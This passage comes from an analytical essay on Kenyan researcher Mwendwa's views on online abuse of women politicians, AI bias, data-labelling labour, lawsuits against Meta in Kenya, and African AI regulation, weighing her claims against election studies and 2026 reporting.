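The evidence for this is weak. The fall is only 0.4 percentage points, which a few cabinet reshuffles could produce. Presidents and prime ministers usually choose ministers, so online abuse could affect the figure only indirectly, for instance by leaving fewer experienced women to appoint. That could happen over many years, but it is a poor explanation for a small change in one year. Her case would be stronger if cabinets had lost more women in the countries where abuse had grown most, but she doesn't make that comparison.

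### Do platforms reward the attacks?

Mwendwa links this abuse to how platforms make money. She told TechCabal that they favour posts that get a reaction, and that attacks on women leaders get plenty. The companies earn from the extra attention while the women suffer the abuse. *After the Ballots*, by houseofseshat, describes a meeting where a young Ugandan politician said much the same after her 2026 campaign: "The algorithm does not reward truth, it rewards engagement." She said a false story had already spread across the country by the time her team had drafted a careful reply.

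This is a plausible account of platforms that depend on advertising, but neither election study tests it. The researchers collected replies to candidates, but didn't see which posts the platforms had promoted or whether abusive replies reached more people than polite ones. In Uganda they couldn't even get access to CrowdTangle, Facebook's tool for tracking public posts. The companies hold the data needed to test the account, which helps explain why Mwendwa complains so much about researchers losing access.

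She also argues that memes make a male leader seem charismatic and easy to relate to, while a woman "ends up" punished by similar content. The Ugandan figures partly fit this, since satire reached many more men's accounts than women's. But *Amplified Abuse* counts satire as online violence, and if Mwendwa is right that jokes help men, much of the satire they received did them no harm. An experiment could test her idea by showing voters the same meme about a man and a woman and asking how they would vote.

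Her most disturbing example is Marielle Franco, a Brazilian councillor who faced coordinated online attacks before her murder in 2018. Mwendwa says most of the people behind those attacks have never faced consequences. The case shows how serious the danger to women politicians may be, but it doesn't show that a platform's design spread the attacks or that the attacks led to her murder.

### What the reports recommend

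In the Ugandan study, Kakande and colleagues ask civil society groups to train women politicians in digital safety and to set up a dedicated team with the government to deal with hacking, leaked images and similar attacks. They ask technology companies for better ways to report abuse, more moderation in local languages, and lists of hateful terms that local people help update. They insist that the women under attack should not have to solve the problem themselves.

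The Kenyan recommendations rely more on law. The researchers want the Political Parties Act to define online violence and set out remedies, and the Political Parties Disputes Tribunal to hear cases. They also call for changes to the 2018 cybercrime law and training for police and prosecutors. The interviews suggest that enforcement matters most. Four of the 29 women had identified their abusers and had them arrested, but nobody followed up the cases. Only three had ever received digital safety training.

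Neither study recommends that platforms change how they rank posts. This omission is surprising given Mwendwa's later argument, because faster reporting and better moderation deal with an attack only after it has begun to spread.

*Byte Bullies* also warns that the fight against online violence "must not be used as an excuse" to restrict free expression. This sound warning applies to the researchers' own categories too. A law that punished everything they count as trolling would make it risky to tell a politician that she had lost relevance. In Uganda, for example, the authorities have used the Computer Misuse Act, which is supposed to protect women online, against feminist dissenters such as the activist Stella Nyanzi, according to Global Voices' *Women politicians face tech-facilitated violence in Uganda's 2026 elections* (2026).

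### Uganda in 2026 and Kenya in 2027

Uganda voted again in January 2026, and the attacks that Global Voices describes look similar to the earlier ones. When Gloria Nawaya, who was born with HIV, announced she was running for a youth seat in parliament, a former university vice-chancellor replied that such posts fed the idea that young women seek seats to sleep with male members. Yvonne Mpambara, who hoped to run for president, said men called her "the makeup president" and accused her of being a Rwandan spy who was sleeping with Rwanda's leader. That rumour is a much clearer case of gendered disinformation than the one about Naggayi. This time, some attackers also used AI-generated images.

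Without a count like the one from 2021, these examples can't show whether abuse has grown, but women politicians certainly felt it was serious. Before the vote, speakers at a meeting in Kampala said online violence was silencing women, and one urged the Uganda Communications Commission to crack down on abusers, according to Monitor's *Women in politics cry out over online violence ahead of 2026 elections*. But giving the commission more power over speech would be risky, because it had ordered the internet shutdown in 2021.

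Kenya's constitution sets the next general election for 10 August 2027. It is unclear whether the country will have changed its party law or given the tribunal its new role by then. Researchers could prepare more easily by drawing up the word list before the campaign starts, checking the classifier against hand-labelled comments, and publishing separate error rates for women and men.

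## What harms does she see in AI, and what policies does she want?

Mwendwa blames most of the harm she sees in AI on training data, the pictures, text and recordings a system learns from. She told the International Forum for Democratic Studies that AI tools have so far copied and magnified existing prejudices, with lasting effects on women and other marginalised groups. Training data explains some of her examples well, but it is a less convincing explanation for the fake images that people use to attack politicians.

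### Skewed pictures and fake ones

Her main examples come from image generators, which make pictures from written requests. She said that a request for a future African country with good roads may produce a picture with tarmac but no footpath or streetlights, while the same request for an American city produces something close to a utopia. Asked for a Kenyan village, certain models show women in menial jobs and men in higher-status work. Her explanation is plausible, because image generators tend to repeat whatever is common in their training pictures.

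She applies the same idea to elections, where people now use these tools to make campaign posters. She said some of the posters show women only as voters in the crowd, never as candidates or election officials. She fears that first-time voters who never see a woman pictured as a candidate will be less likely to support one.

Mwendwa names no model and gives no counts to support her claim about pictures, but anyone could check it by running the same request a few hundred times on several models and counting the results. Her examples probably date from about 2024, since she mentions recent protests in Kenya, and newer models may behave differently. The effect on voters is harder to establish and would need an experiment. A woman running for office can also put her own photograph on her poster.

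Mwendwa also worries about synthetic media, meaning AI-generated images, audio or video. She said people had used it to abuse others after elections and during the Kenyan protests. The AI-generated images in Uganda's 2026 campaign are a later example. At Kenya's national internet governance forum in 2026, the audience watched realistic fake videos of Barack Obama and Kamala Harris giving personal messages to Kenyan technology leaders. People laughed, then fell silent, according to CIO Africa's *Kenya's Internet Governance Forum Signals A Continent Ready To Lead* (2026). The demonstration suggests that fakes are now convincing, but it doesn't show how often people use them against Kenyan women.

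Mwendwa said that when a regulator restricts generative AI during an election, people hire someone in another country to make the fakes. This is a good argument against relying on national rules alone. She also blames data taken from Africa, but this is less persuasive, because someone faking a politician mainly needs pictures of her, which she has to publish to win votes. A model trained on more African faces would probably make better fakes, so the representative data Mwendwa wants could worsen this kind of abuse even if it made posters fairer.

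### Faces and languages

In *Data literacy is about building informed, active citizens*, an interview by Kaplan for the magazine D+C, Mwendwa says that biased datasets produce face recognition that works poorly on darker skin. (Her colleague Maureen Kasuku contributed to the interview.) She cites no test, but software trained on few dark-skinned faces may well be worse at telling them apart. An error that leads police to arrest the wrong person is far more serious than one that keeps a phone from unlocking.

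More accurate face recognition would also be a better tool for surveillance. Pollicy writers Sinha and Zulfa describe this kind of danger in their 2023 handbook, *Towards Afro-feminist AI*. In a fictional story called "Inclusion as a trap", a charity offers digital lessons to children in a refugee camp. The charity's owner, a technology company, secretly uses the families' data to build a race-detection system for border control.

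Mwendwa's complaint about language has better support. Africans speak more than 1,000 languages, and she told Kaplan there is little fact-checking in Kiswahili or Sheng, a Kenyan slang, so false stories go unchallenged. Her Ugandan election study had a similar problem with software built for English.

More recently, unnamed Meta employees told the Guardian that the company's AI moderation struggles with nuance, especially outside English, and often removes posts that should stay up, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026). Meta replied that in its tests the newer AI makes 13 percent fewer mistakes than human moderators. Both could be right. A language with few posts hardly affects an average, so moderation in Luganda could get worse while the overall figure improved. The employees spoke about non-English languages in general, so Meta would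 have to publish error rates for each language to show whether this is happening.

### The people who label the data

AI companies and platforms also depend on data workers, who are paid to label training data or moderate content. Mwendwa told Kaplan that gig workers in Nairobi are underpaid to train global AI systems. According to TechCabal, her friends at the Data Labelers Association have documented how recruiters describe the work as a quick task and have workers sign non-disclosure agreements. The workers then see extreme violence and child abuse without support. Mwendwa explains this in economic terms, saying that companies "will always find labour" for such tasks where laws are still catching up.

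The secrecy agreements probably make the other problems worse, because a worker who isn't allowed to describe her job can't warn applicants about it or easily compare her pay with anyone else's.

Former Facebook moderators in Nairobi have made similar claims in court. They say they earned about $2.20 an hour, while moderators in other countries got $18 to $20 (Muthoni, 2026, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). Some said they were paid 60,000 shillings ($414) a month for eight-hour days, according to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*. Over 22 working days, that is about $2.35 an hour, close to the $2.20 figure. The comparison with other countries ignores differences in living costs, but these are unlikely to explain an eightfold gap.

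Doctors diagnosed more than 140 of the roughly 190 moderators with severe post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions, according to the Washington Examiner's *At least 140 Kenyans sue Meta over practices that caused 'severe PTSD'*. People who sue are not a random sample, so the share of all moderators with these conditions may be lower. Meta and its contractors deny the claims and say they had professionals available to support moderators' mental health.

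A newer case matches Mwendwa's account more closely. In August 2026, Muthoni reported that 30 former workers were suing Meta and Sama, its outsourcing contractor in Nairobi. Their work included labelling footage from Meta's smart glasses to train AI. One man says he saw only sexual material on his first day, and was given a non-disclosure agreement to sign when he protested. The workers showed the court an exit form that bars them from discussing the job for five years. They want the court to cancel the secrecy agreement and award each of them 100 million shillings. Kenya's data protection office had opened an investigation into the glasses in March, according to HapaKenya (2026).

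### The Fair Digital Kazi Manifesto

Pollicy's main response to labour issues is the manifesto *Fair Digital Kazi* ("kazi" is Swahili for "work"). Pollicy published it on 1 May 2025, after a session with workers, activists and labour organisers at a conference in Nairobi that February. The manifesto has no named author but lists Mwendwa as the contact person, with the title "Chief of Sustainability", although Kaplan's interview from about the same time gives her title as executive director.

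The manifesto covers drivers and couriers as well as data workers. Its eight concerns include unclear pay, missing contracts and workers whom platforms wrongly class as independent contractors. It makes seven demands:

- Recognise platform workers as essential to the labour force.
- Pay for African research and teaching on digital work.
- Write platform workers into labour law, with fair wages and social protection.
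- Open the algorithms that assign jobs and pay to audit, and let a person review any suspension.
- Protect unions and oblige platforms to bargain in good faith.
- Set up anonymous channels for reporting harassment, with consequences for offenders.
- Limit the data that platforms collect about workers, and let workers see, correct or delete it.

The demand for human review is the most practical, since drivers need someone to appeal to when an algorithm closes their account. The demands on harassment address a problem that Pollicy also raises in *Beyond The Hustle*, a blog post about women who take up such work on top of unpaid duties at home.

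The manifesto leaves important gaps for content moderators, though. None of its demands mentions secrecy agreements, and it concentrates on workers who have no legal employer. The Nairobi moderators did have one, Sama, and wanted Meta to share the responsibility. The manifesto's "Enforcement" section only asks others to adopt it. Kenya has since discussed extending labour protection to gig workers, but they still lack it, according to the consultancy africapractice's *Protecting workers in digital supply chains*.

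### Can African courts hold a platform to account?

Mwendwa told TechCabal that many governments give up on pursuing platforms because the companies have no local office. She said a case takes years, costs a lot, and requires datasets and a lawyer from the global North. TechCabal cites the example of Nigeria, which won a $220 million fine against Meta that the company had not fully paid by April 2026.

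Kenya is the best test of her claim, with four lawsuits under way against Meta.

| Who is suing | Start | Main complaint | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Motaung, a former moderator | May 2022 | Human trafficking, working conditions, union busting | Waiting for a ruling |
| About 185 former moderators | March 2023 | Unfair dismissal, hiring ban by the next contractor | Waiting for a ruling |
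| Two Ethiopians and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan rights group | December 2022 | Facebook amplified hatred during the Tigray war | In the High Court, arguing over new evidence |
| 30 former data workers | Reported August 2026 | Secrecy agreements, sexual and violent material | At an early stage |

In the first three cases, Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it because it is not registered in the country, but it lost each time (Nothias, *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*). In Motaung's case, the judge accepted that Meta offers its products to Kenyans and earns advertising money there. Another judge called Meta the "true employer" of the 185 moderators, partly because they worked with its software. In September 2024, the Court of Appeal let both cases continue.

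One of the Ethiopians is Abrham Meareg. Gunmen killed his father, a chemistry professor, in 2021, three weeks after the first Facebook post inciting people against him. According to Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, the High Court agreed in 2025 to hear the case because Facebook had a content review centre in Nairobi when the case began.

The missing office has therefore been less of an obstacle than Mwendwa suggests. A Kenyan lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, has led these three cases, although the British non-profit Foxglove supports her. Mwendwa is right about the delay. Capital FM's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners* (2026) reports that the labour court was to rule on both moderators' cases on 12 February 2026 but postponed. There is no sign of a ruling since.

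Interim orders have not helped much either. In June 2023 the court ordered Meta to provide psychiatric care and Sama to keep paying the moderators. A speaker on Tech Policy Press said Meta and Sama ignored court orders. Mediation failed that autumn, and in December a judge refused to hold Meta in contempt.

The courts' reasons matter for future cases because a company could avoid a rule based on a review centre by moving the work to another country, while a rule based on local users and advertising would be much harder to avoid. Meta has already moved some of its work. In April 2026 it ended a large data-labelling contract with Sama, which then laid off 1,108 people in Nairobi, according to *Sama to Lay Off 1,100 Workers in Kenya After Meta Contract Ends* by the reporter Caleb Sama (2026). HapaKenya mentions speculation that Meta was retreating from scrutiny, but nobody has shown that.

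Such losses help explain why a government might hesitate. Gathimba argues that Kenya's government has in effect sided with Meta because it wants outsourcing jobs. Ngugi (2026) reports in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* that the Oversight Lab, a group that works on accountability in African technology, wants the state to investigate the companies and regulate outsourcing more tightly.

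### Better data and more Africans

Mwendwa's first remedy is for communities to help create and vet datasets, so that companies stop scraping content without consent. She told Kaplan that Pollicy had stressed this in the Fair Digital Kazi Manifesto, but the manifesto covers data about workers and contains no demand for vetting training sets. Sinha and Zulfa warn that participation is often not genuine. It takes time and money, people have little choice about joining, and designers rarely use what they hear. Mwendwa also rejects token participation, though she doesn't say who would speak for a community whose members disagreed.

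She adds that 1,000 diverse, well-documented examples are better than 10,000 random ones. This rule of thumb holds when the random examples mostly leave out the people the system is meant to cover. Suppose a company wants to detect abuse in Luganda, and one in 200 of its random posts is in that language. Its 10,000 posts contain only 50 useful examples, while a set of 1,000 split equally among four languages contains 250. Documentation also helps, because a larger dataset can average out random labelling mistakes but can't correct for a slur that the labellers always miss.

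The rule fails for English in the same example, because the random set probably has thousands of English posts. It also fails when a model must learn a language from scratch, which takes far more text. Small, careful datasets are most useful for adjusting and testing a model already trained on a large collection. Mwendwa goes too far when she says AI that understands Kiswahili slang will "always" outperform generic global models, because a large general model may understand the slang too.

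Her second remedy is for technology companies to hire more Africans, especially into positions of power. She told TechCabal that the number of African and black women at these companies had fallen sharply since they cut their diversity programmes, but she gave no figures. She is right to stress power, because Sama had more than a thousand people in Nairobi working for Meta, and by their own account they had little say over what they saw.

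She also wants civil society to teach people about data in local languages. She told Kaplan that many schools lack a proper internet connection and that most materials are in English or French. Pollicy runs a free course that teaches young people to analyse data in spreadsheets and write policy briefs. These skills should help them argue with officials, but they offer less protection against fake videos convincing enough to silence a room of technology professionals.

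### The 2023 handbook

*Towards Afro-feminist AI* is much more specific about regulation. Sinha and Zulfa wrote it and Neema Iyer reviewed it. Mwendwa has no credit.

Sinha and Zulfa open with a survey of more than 700 academics and researchers, half of whom saw at least a 10 percent chance that future AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. They call the coverage "fear-mongering" and argue that it credits statistical models with "sentient, superhuman abilities" and distracts from real and more ordinary dangers. Their objection doesn't really answer the survey. Researchers' guesses are weak evidence, but a system can be dangerous without being sentient, and we can't infer much about what it can do from the fact that it is statistical. Mwendwa herself does not seem to have spoken publicly about extreme risks from advanced AI.

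Sinha and Zulfa want regulators to ask whether people have to use a system. A farmer can ignore an AI forecast, so clear information and industry rules may be enough. Police officers can't refuse software that the state has adopted, so they should be consulted regularly. Credit scoring is legally voluntary, but borrowers may soon have no alternative, so the state should consider regulating it. This is a sensible way to look past formal consent. The policing example is odd, however, because the people the police watch have the least choice. Sinha and Zulfa partly make up for this by asking separately about the gap between a system's users and the people it affects.

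They want authorities to act against discrimination before harm occurs. They propose an equality duty, which would oblige public bodies to give "due regard" to ending discrimination and to promote equal opportunity. An official could consider discrimination and still buy a biased system, so the duty would probably work only if courts were willing to examine such decisions. They also want developers to hire more women and minorities and to bring in social scientists.

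Their safety rules depend on how likely and how severe the harm is:

- If both are high, as with predictive policing based on incomplete data, the state should ban the system until its developers fix it.
- If harm is unlikely but severe, as with flood prediction, the state should assess the effect on human rights.
- If harm is likely but mild, even one injured person should be able to get compensation.
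- If both are low, industry codes may be enough.

They say nobody should deploy a system when nobody can reasonably estimate the likelihood or severity of its harms. Read literally, this rule would also cover advanced AI whose extreme risks are in dispute, a subject they dismiss at the start. The scheme is also inconsistent about credit scoring. They list it among the systems to ban when the data is incomplete, but elsewhere suggest pilot projects and certified data practices.

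On data exploitation, they argue that focusing too much on individual consent has favoured American companies. They want communities to bargain collectively over data, through data trusts or similar stewards.

### Where African policy stands

Before the Hamburg Declaration on Responsible AI was due for adoption in June 2025, Mwendwa told Kaplan that its values of dignity, inclusivity and sustainability suited Pollicy, but that such declarations matter only if they change something in practice. She wanted a central role for the global South in rulemaking, accountability for past data exploitation, and measures of impact that go beyond technical performance.

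Her view of the African Union's Data Policy Framework is less clear. TechCabal describes the framework as a sign of progress, mostly in the reporter's words, and quotes her as optimistic but realistic. She says the challenge now is enforcement. Sinha and Zulfa like the framework because it encourages states to recognise collective privacy rights and data trusts.

The African Union also has a Continental AI Strategy, but the continent still has 55 separate governance regimes, according to *Africa's Digital Infrastructure Imperative* (Munga, 2026). Kenya doesn't yet have an AI law, but Senator Karen Nyamu has proposed one. Its aims are accountable AI, innovation and the protection of human rights, according to a digest of the proposal, *The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (Parliament of Kenya, 2026). The bill had its first reading on 2 April and was waiting for its second at the end of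 August, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (Mzalendo, 2026).

The bill would make it a crime to misuse AI-generated content, iAfrica reports. That addresses Mwendwa's worry about synthetic media, though a vague offence could also cover satire. The bill would also create an AI commissioner, appointed by the president with parliament's approval, who could compel testimony and inspect systems, according to ITWeb Africa's *Kenya moves to create AI watchdog*.

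Mwendwa wants civil society to have a seat in oversight, and a single presidential appointee falls far short of that. In *Against All Odds* (Botti-Lodovico, 2024), the Kenyan lawyer Linda Bonyo describes a similar weakness in the country's gender equality commission, which lacks money and political independence and whose members the president usually appoints. A single civil society member would not solve this without a secure budget and access to the commissioner's findings.

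Other Africans have different priorities. Some people in Kenyan technology policy called AI regulation premature and too close to the European Union's model, according to Vellum's *Examining Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges*. Munga, a former adviser to the Kenyan government, puts infrastructure first. Only 36 percent of Africans use the internet, although more than 80 percent live within reach of a broadband signal. She attributes this gap mainly to a lack of skills and the cost of phones and data, and warns that debates about AI and frontier risks must not distract from connectivity.

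Munga's figures are a fair challenge to a programme that concentrates on platforms and AI. But some of Mwendwa's concerns should be addressed before everyone has internet access, because someone can fake a video of a woman who has never been online.

Bonyo wants more capital for women's start-ups and easier visas for their founders. She points to Lelapa AI, an African company that trains models on Indigenous languages. Supporting start-ups could conflict with Mwendwa's call for foreign companies to hire more Africans, since a large platform can outbid a start-up for the same engineers. Mwendwa also wants Africans to build their own tools, but doesn't say whether that or hiring by foreign companies should come first. Bonyo recommends that African countries borrow from the British and American AI safety institutes, and she doesn't see local industry as a reason to delay regulation.
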